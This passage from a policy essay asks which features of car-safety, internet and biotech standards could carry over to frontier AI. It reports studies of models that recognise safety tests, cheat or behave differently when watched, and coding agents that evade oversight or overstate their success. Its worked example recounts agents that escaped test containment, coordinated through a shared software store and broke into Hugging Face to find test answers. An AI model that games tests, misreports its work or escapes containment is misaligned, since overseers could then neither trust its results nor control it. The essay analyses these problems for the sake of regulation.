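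Heidari and colleagues looked for the emergent kind inside six openly available models. They trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to tell test questions from ordinary conversations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best classifier for each model scored above 0.7. These scores are modest, and benchmark questions differ from ordinary chat in style as well as purpose. But the models almost never wrote that they were in a test, so reading their answers would not have revealed the distinction. In the two models whose training stages were public, the distinction was present before the developers had trained them to act as assistants.

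Frontier models are better at recognizing when they are being tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that one model, when asked, identified standard safety tests as tests 98.9 to 100 percent of the time and mistook real conversations for tests only 5.4 percent of the time.

Recognising a test doesn't always improve the score, however. In November 2026, Hsu and Arnesen reported in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real work, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in tests than on the road. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and false descriptions moved the results in opposite directions.

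Other evidence suggests that models, like Volkswagen's cars, behave better when they detect a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, found that suppressing a model's awareness of testing made covert misbehaviour more common and that adding awareness made it rarer. In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found that Fable 5.2 cheated on a task 34 percent of the time, but 7 percent of the time after one added line explained that the task belonged to a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic publishes how often this awareness influences a choice (in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36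 percent for Opus 5.5) but not whether the model then behaves better or worse.

The nearest AI equivalent of a road test is to have an unreleased model continue real conversations from partway through. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI did this with recent conversations after removing identifying details. According to The Decoder, the model judged these simulated conversations to be tests about as rarely as it did real ones. The method works less well for coding, where a model may use hundreds of tools that are hard to simulate.

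Outsiders can do some of this too. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 real coding sessions for the research group Transluce. In the public part of the data, agents seriously evaded oversight in 1.9 percent of sessions and seriously overstated their success in 1.8 percent. In Transluce's own sessions, both rates were close to zero. But the company that runs a model has the best record of how people use it, and OpenAI has warned that older public conversations may miss current failures because people now use AI differently. Anyone can hire a Passat and test it, but outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only internally.

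One fundamental difference from the Volkswagen case is that a frontier AI model can behave differently in tests than in ordinary use even if nobody designed it to. A company could certify such a model in good faith, so penalties for deliberate fraud would not deter the certification. The method that caught Volkswagen still applies, because comparing tests with ordinary use reveals a difference whatever caused it.

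### Money and rivalry

In the summer of 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition stating that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did.

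Interoperability standards have a different structure. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to follow a standard. The payoffs below are invented, and only their order matters. B's payoffs mirror A's.

| Who follows the standard | A's payoff, interoperability standard | A's payoff, safety standard |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 8 |
| Only A | 2 | 1 |
| Only B | 4 | 10 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |

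With an interoperability standard, company A does best by doing whatever company B does. If B follows the standard, A gets 10 by following and 4 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 2 by following and 4 by refusing. Once every company follows, none wants to leave, but an industry can also get stuck with none following, as it did for years with IPv6. With a safety standard, A does better by ignoring it whatever B does. If B follows, A gets 10 by ignoring the standard and 8 by following. If B ignores it, A gets 4 by ignoring it and 1 by following. B has the same incentives, so both ignore the standard and get 4, when both would get 8 by following.

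An inspector can change this. If the inspector catches a violation with probability *p* and the fine is *F*, ignoring the standard costs a company *pF* on average. Following is then the better choice whatever the rival does if

*pF* > 3.

An inspector who catches half of all violations therefore needs a fine above 6. Under the White House accord, *F* is zero.

Rivals who expect to deal with each other for a long time can manage without fines. Suppose each follows the standard until the other breaks it, then ignores it permanently. By cheating, A gains 2 once and loses 4 in every later round. If δ is the weight A gives to each round relative to the one before, cheating doesn't pay as long as

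4δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2,

so δ must be at least one third. If cheating brought 40 instead of 10, A would gain 32 once, and δ would have to be at least 0.89. Carmakers in 2003 faced the same kind of temptation, since a lower SUV frame protected other people at the maker's expense, but no company could have captured the market by saving that money. AI companies may have far more to gain. Axios estimates that about 40 percent of the stock market's value is tied to hopes for AI.

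So far this is a difference of degree. It would become a difference of kind if the first company to build a self-improving AI gained a lead nobody could close, because there would be no later rounds in which to punish it. That scenario is a forecast, and the safety argument depends on one too. If a company believes that ignoring the standard could bring a catastrophe on itself, its payoff from cheating falls. Once that payoff drops below 8, the company will follow the standard as long as its rival does, as with an interoperability standard. The dilemma is therefore hardest to solve when some companies doubt the danger, and the heads of Nvidia and Meta have already opposed parts of the coordination effort.

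### Countries outside an agreement

The carmakers' agreements applied to vehicles for the American market. Toyota and BMW signed because they sell cars there, and the companies that signed the braking pledge accounted for almost the whole market. A foreign company that sold no cars in the United States could ignore the pledge without making American roads more dangerous or taking American customers from the signatories.

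On the internet, a country that refuses to adopt a standard mostly hurts itself, because its users lose connections or security. When a European body published a weaker variant of TLS 1.3 for company networks, it mainly hurt those who chose to use it.

Asilomar is closer to AI, because dangerous organisms can cross borders. About a third of the participants came from abroad, and the 1974 letter addressed scientists throughout the world. But the binding rules came from an American funder, and Martin Cline went to Israel and Italy to perform an unapproved gene experiment on patients.

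A Chinese company outside an American agreement could win customers from the companies inside it, and its models could help someone attack those companies over the internet. Axios reports that American companies and officials fear giving up the lead to China, whose open-weight models anyone can download and run. A government can ban the sale of a foreign model, as it can with a foreign car, but it can't stop downloads at the border. This is a difference in kind from the carmakers' and internet agreements. The problem is new to companies' technical agreements but not to governments, since arms-control negotiators have long dealt with rivals who gain by staying outside a treaty.

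American and Chinese companies do share a technical problem, which is that some models recognise safety tests and adjust their behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, found this in several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Regulators in both countries equally need a solution if they want to trust test results.

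### Who should write the newest standards

Roberts and Ziosi asked whether established standards bodies can deal with such new problems. They interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards, and focused on bias in large language models. They concluded that ISO and similar bodies should keep to "trailing-edge" problems, on which good practice is fairly settled, and leave "leading-edge" ones to faster organisations such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes. For example, ISO might require a company to test for bias, while a consortium supplied and updated the test.

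Speed was only one of their reasons. Consensus is also hard to reach when the question involves values. One interviewee said that a standard based on the American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring would be illegal to use in Britain. Attempts to include more people sometimes slowed the work further, because newcomers reopened questions that the group had nearly settled. Large companies could also outlast everyone else. One interviewee contrasted people paid to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil-society experts who struggled to find five hours.

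Roberts and Ziosi note that the internet's history supports their conclusion, because ISO's own attempts at internet standards lost out to the younger IETF. The history of car safety also supports it, because the IIHS could replace its crash tests without waiting for a rulemaking, while federal regulators started from standards that engineers already knew. By contrast, the W3C's accessibility guidelines became hard to change once governments had written them into law.

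TLS 1.3 is a partial counterexample. The IETF was nearly thirty years old when work began, yet it used current research in cryptography and changed the design when academics found a flaw. It could do this because most participants wanted a working protocol. Roberts and Ziosi recognise that safety standards lack this incentive and need outside pressure, which is why they would keep a role for the older bodies.

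Roberts and Ziosi's proposal is weakest on independence. They note that the faster organisations work closely with AI companies, and the cases suggest that these ties matter more than an organisation's age. The IIHS was quick and demanding, but insurers funded it. The carmakers' own pledge was quick and set a test that their cars could already pass. Roberts and Ziosi also chose a subject on which people disagree about values, and they do not claim that it represents all of AI. Hardly anyone disputes that a model should not help build a biological weapon, so the obstacles to standards there are more likely to be speed and secrecy. Their interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent from formal standards work, but the company now takes part in ISO's AI committee.

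## Which features could carry over to frontier AI safety

A feature of an older arrangement is worth borrowing if the conditions that made it work also exist in frontier AI, or if someone can create them.

### Safety tests that two teams can reproduce

The IETF's two-implementations rule relies on two teams working separately from the same text, so that each exposes the other's misreadings. For AI, the text would describe a safety test, such as measuring how much a model helps a beginner break into a company's network. Two outside teams would each write their own tasks and software from it and test the same model. If their results differed by more than chance could explain, the description would be too vague to become a standard.

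Suppose each team writes 100 tasks, and the model completes 62 of one team's and 41 of the other's. The standard error of the gap between two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* tasks, is

√([*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n*),

which is about 7 percentage points here. Chance alone seldom produces a gap of more than twice that, or 14 points, so a gap of 21 almost certainly means that the teams tested different things. Perhaps one of them set harder tasks or gave the model better tools.

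Governments have come close to trying this. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 model together and found that small differences in method could change the results. The tests covered general knowledge, factual errors and performance in several languages, but not dangerous abilities.

The main obstacle is access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want audits to be reproducible wherever feasible, but they point out that developers give outsiders access under individually negotiated contracts and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. To reproduce an audit, a second team needs the same access as the first, and the developer decides whether to give it.

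Two teams can also agree that a dangerous model is harmless if neither tries hard enough to draw out its abilities, or if the model detects both tests and underperforms. The rule is hard to apply to biological weapons, because a description detailed enough for a second team to work from might also help an attacker.

### Open drafting

Academic cryptographers found a flaw in a draft of TLS 1.3 because the drafts were public and anyone could join the mailing list. An AI standards body could also draft its tests in public and leave only the hazardous details to a closed group. Britain's AI Security Institute has done part of this by publishing its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use or improve. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning so far involves only those three companies.

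Formal openness does little for people who don't have time to take part. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) draws lessons for AI from workshops on standards in banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. It recommends that professional organisations set up funds to help people gain access to AI standards. It also describes how, in workplace safety, an industry association files its members' shared opinion on a proposed rule anonymously. This lets companies share what they know with less fear of liability, which AI companies facing lawsuits might welcome.

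An open process could also include Chinese developers without a treaty. Huawei engineers have written IETF standards alongside American competitors for years, and Chinese AI researchers could join a public mailing list about safety tests just as easily.

But IETF participants can check a proposal on their own computers, while nobody outside a frontier company can check its claims about unreleased models. If the companies keep their test evidence private, outsiders on the mailing list will be arguing about tests they cannot run.

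### Free licences for safety methods

The W3C's patent policy succeeded because each company gave up fees on its own patents and could use everyone else's for free. A similar rule for AI would require every member of a standards group to license any patent that a safety method needs. Patents have not been much of an obstacle so far, and companies already give some safety tools away. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which uses AI models to probe other models for misbehaviour, and OpenAI released a model that sorts content according to a safety policy.

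A company with a free licence to use a safety method would still have to pay to run it. Anthropic's early filters against questions about dangerous weapons added about 24 percent to the computing power needed for each answer. Anthropic later reported a version that added about 1 percent. Knowing how to build that version would help a rival far more than permission to use the old one.

Companies may also be reluctant to share safety methods that improve their products. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training models on human judgements, which they had developed partly to make AI safer. The method later made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. A company that expects its next safety method to have similar commercial value has a reason to keep it secret.

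### Precautions matched to risk

The biologists at Asilomar could set precautions without measuring the danger because they could rank experiments. In September 2023 Anthropic applied the same idea to its models with a scale of AI Safety Levels:

- **ASL-1:** systems that pose no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program
- **ASL-2:** models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but offer little that a search engine would not
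- **ASL-3:** models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set requirements for protecting models against theft and misuse at each AI Safety Level (ASL) it defined, and left the higher levels for later. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer rule that out. The organisers at Asilomar had likewise called for precautions while the risks were still uncertain.

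OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar scales. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) describes the levels as clear triggers for action, but ones that stay internal to each company. He cites experiments in which players had to pool enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. He thinks AI companies have the same problem as long as they disagree about which risks are unacceptable and cannot see how the others would respond. With a common scale, each company would at least know when its rivals were supposed to act.

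Companies' own risk scales sometimes change what they do. OpenAI paused some internal work on its Astra model in August 2026 after the model reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Fortune (2026). But each company also interprets its own scale. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its safety commitments when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, Fortune reported. OpenAI replied that its policy required the disputed safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. California's attorney general could ask a court to settle the question, because state law now makes such commitments binding.

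Timing is a more serious problem. A biologist following the Asilomar rules chose the containment before doing the experiment. AI companies usually assign a model's level after testing it, and they switch off some safeguards during the tests to see what the model can do. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during such a test. Precautions matched to risk would have to start at the highest level a new model might plausibly reach and loosen only after testing.

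### A tester paid by those who bear the losses

The IIHS could give popular cars poor grades because its money came from insurers, who pay out less when fewer people get hurt. An AI equivalent would be a laboratory that insurers fund together, with results that affect how much developers pay for insurance.

Brundage and colleagues propose that such a tester audit the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They grade audits by how much confidence the findings deserve.

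| AI Assurance Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge a particular system, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| 2 | See more confidential information and assess the company more broadly | The near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Take still less on trust, across all relevant systems and risks | Not yet feasible |
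| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The outside review of the Hugging Face intrusion shows how far a company can limit its investigators. OpenAI gave the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research access, but Mission Local reports that the company limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although its staff had noticed irregular activity in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or fixed the problem. The deadlines announced for the White House accord leave open how much access its auditors will get.

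Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the AI industry. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. California has since passed two laws on AI auditors. One creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and the other sets up a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but neither makes insurers pay the auditors.

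A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company already combines audits with insurance, mainly for businesses that use AI agents. Some other insurers, however, have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to answer those requests quickly, and to require frontier companies that sell to government to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

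Insurers could test cars sensibly because they paid thousands of similar claims every year. They have no such record for an AI catastrophe, and they limit what they will pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the policy pays at most $1 billion, the insurer's expected loss is only $1 million a year, so its financial interest in preventing the disaster is a thousandth of society's. Insurers would probably do better with frequent, moderate harms, such as agents that delete a customer's data.

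If an accident at an American nuclear plant costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, federal law makes the operators of other plants contribute up to a fixed amount. A similar rule would give each frontier AI company a financial interest in its rivals' precautions, but Congress would have to pass it, because a company confident in its own safety would not accept it voluntarily.

### Published ratings

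IIHS grades worked because buyers could compare cars and because the institute crashed the cars itself. Most published ratings of AI companies are based on what the companies disclose. In late 2025, a Stanford group that scores their transparency found that only three of 13 companies regularly reported incidents and that average scores had fallen over the year, according to CalMatters (2025). The group had also revised its questions, which may explain part of the fall. No company got better than a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety grades. The institute has campaigned for a pause, so companies can dismiss its grades more easily than carmakers could dismiss crash tests funded by insurers.

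An AI version of crash testing would involve publishing each model's results on tests that change often enough to stay hard. But people choose an AI model for its usefulness and price. A poorly rated car endangers its buyer, whereas a model that helps someone make a weapon mostly endangers strangers. Ratings are therefore more likely to influence large customers, whose own data and systems are at risk.

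Narayanan and colleagues describe ratings that put more pressure on those being rated. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publishes lists of countries that do too little to stop money laundering and other illicit finance. A listed country's banks find it harder to do business abroad, so its government has a strong reason to get off the list. Governments could similarly refuse to buy models with poor ratings, much as Brundage and colleagues propose making audits part of public purchasing, especially in health and defence.

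### A law with recalls

Federal crash standards applied to every carmaker selling in the country, and a company that broke them had to notify owners and fix the cars. For AI, a recall would mean withdrawing a model, which is technically easier than recalling cars if the company runs the model on its own computers. OpenAI, for example, took the prototype mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion out of use within days. But a company cannot withdraw an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, or any model that thieves have copied.

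California's main frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), does not authorize recalls. In November 2026, a report commissioned by the governor recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Its recommendations, which are not yet law, also include state safety standards for all AI companies and state power to cap the development of AI that designs its own successors.

Regulators can issue detailed rules quickly when private standards bodies have already done much of the work, which is why the first crash standards took five months. The usual argument against detailed rules is that they take too long. Narayanan and colleagues heard that a new federal workplace safety standard can take 10 to 12 years, in which an AI company might release more than fifty models, but also that these standards are not supposed to be novel, because they build on private work. Frontier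 AI has few private standards for a legislature to adopt, so a law passed now would have to give a regulator power to adopt them later.

### A worked example: reporting serious incidents

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described a break-in by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had told the police but did not know whose model was responsible. The model was OpenAI's, and during a test of hacking ability its agents had escaped from their closed environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. OpenAI later published a technical report with the dates.

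| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training begin leaving one another messages in a shared software store |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and at around this time a team at OpenAI notices such activity |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of the software store, and shut it down |
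| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, traces it and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, list what outsiders needed to know about the break-in and mostly did not. A shared reporting format based on their questions would ask for:

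- the model involved, even if it is unreleased, and which safeguards were off
- the instructions and incentives the model had, and how strong its containment was
- when the incident began, when staff detected it and when they stopped it
- whether similar incidents had happened before
- when the company told the people affected
- what remains uncertain, and what has to happen before the company resumes the work

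**An IETF-style process** would start with a draft of this form. Several companies would separately use it to describe the same incident from the same evidence, then compare their answers. They would soon find that they disagreed on the time to detection. One would count from the first escape on 26 May to 19 July and get 54 days. Another would start with the escape on 8 July and get 11. A third could answer zero, because an OpenAI team had noticed the first escape at about the time it happened. The group would have to define "began" and "detected" before anyone could compare incidents at different companies.

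An agreed format would also have let Hugging Face send every frontier company a description of the attack to search for in their own records, and OpenAI might have found the match before 19 July. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the attacker's commands, so it had to use a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers. A standard incident number that AI providers could verify might have persuaded them to help.

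The IETF published a format for reporting ordinary computer-security incidents in 2007 and revised it in 2016, although a format from another standards body became more popular. A similar format for AI incidents would be weak because reporting would be voluntary, and a company that didn't report its incidents would lose nothing, just as companies lost nothing by ignoring Do Not Track.

**An insurer-run scheme** would give companies a financial reason to report incidents. Liability policies commonly require customers to promptly report anything that might lead to a claim, and an insurer can refuse to pay if the report is late. OpenAI would then have had a reason to report the events of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, before anyone outside the company had suffered much harm. The insurer could also have asked what OpenAI's staff knew and when, which METR and Redwood did not investigate. With reports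 from many companies, it could have warned all its customers that agents were escaping through shared software stores, without naming anyone.

But insurers respond to claims, and this incident might not produce one. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying he believed there was "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. The direct damage was also small compared with what the attack revealed about the models' abilities, so an insurer might give the incident little weight, and it would have no duty to tell the public. Companies would be tempted not to report incidents if doing so raised their premiums, and a rich company could go without insurance.

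**A legal duty to report incidents** would cover companies that prefer not to disclose them. SB 53 already requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office within 15 days. At a hearing in August, an official from that office said the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

According to Arnold and Llerena, California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, in four categories, three of which require actual harm such as injury or death. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer to get around the developer's controls, that the deception happen outside a test designed to elicit it, and that it show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents may have met the first two conditions, but it is doubtful that they met the third. Arnold and Llerena also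 point out that officials often need the report before they can tell whether an incident meets such conditions.

With a broader definition, the effect of the 15-day limit would have depended on which event started the clock.

| Event that starts the clock | Report due | What was happening by then |
|---|---|---|
| Escape on 26 May | 10 June | The attack was a month away |
| Alert on 27 June | 12 July | The attack was under way |
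| Takeover found on 5 July | 20 July | OpenAI was telling Hugging Face |
| Detection on 19 July | 3 August | The public had known for two weeks |

Only a duty to report the first escape would have given anyone outside the company useful warning. Such a rule would also produce many reports of minor misbehaviour. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic summaries for most incidents and rapid notice only for the most severe. This would save work, but a quarterly summary covering May might have arrived too late to help Hugging Face.

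The current reports also contain little more than a date and a short description. According to the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, usually every three months. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a duty depends on an assessment with no minimum requirements, a company can report less by assessing less. The law's reach is also limited, since a foreign developer with no business in California could ignore it.

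*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made this request after the attack, though it had once opposed the bill. The November recommendations include wider incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state could require companies to use a reporting form that an open standards body maintains. SB 53 already lets the emergency office accept compliance with a federal reporting standard instead of its own, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Legislators would have to let the standards body revise the form, or it would become as hard to change as the W3C's contrast ratio.

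Even a complete report does not specify what to do next. Mengesha points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose common vocabulary for nuclear incidents helps countries understand one another's reports quickly, and to international health rules that set time limits for passing on warnings. In those fields, governments agreed in advance who would notify whom. He proposes a registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would file plans for specified scenarios. In its plan, OpenAI might have promised to stop all tests of a model as soon as its agents reached the internet without permission, and to warn any outside company they had contacted within a day. A public authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

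Companies might file vague plans, or file good ones and ignore them. Mengesha would reward better plans with advantages such as eligibility for government contracts, and have companies post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act. He admits that AI incidents are harder to classify than nuclear ones, but this scenario was simple. On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced the alert to agents using the software store to communicate and move through the network, and still advised that the test need not stop. Under a plan filed in advance, that decision might not have been left to them.
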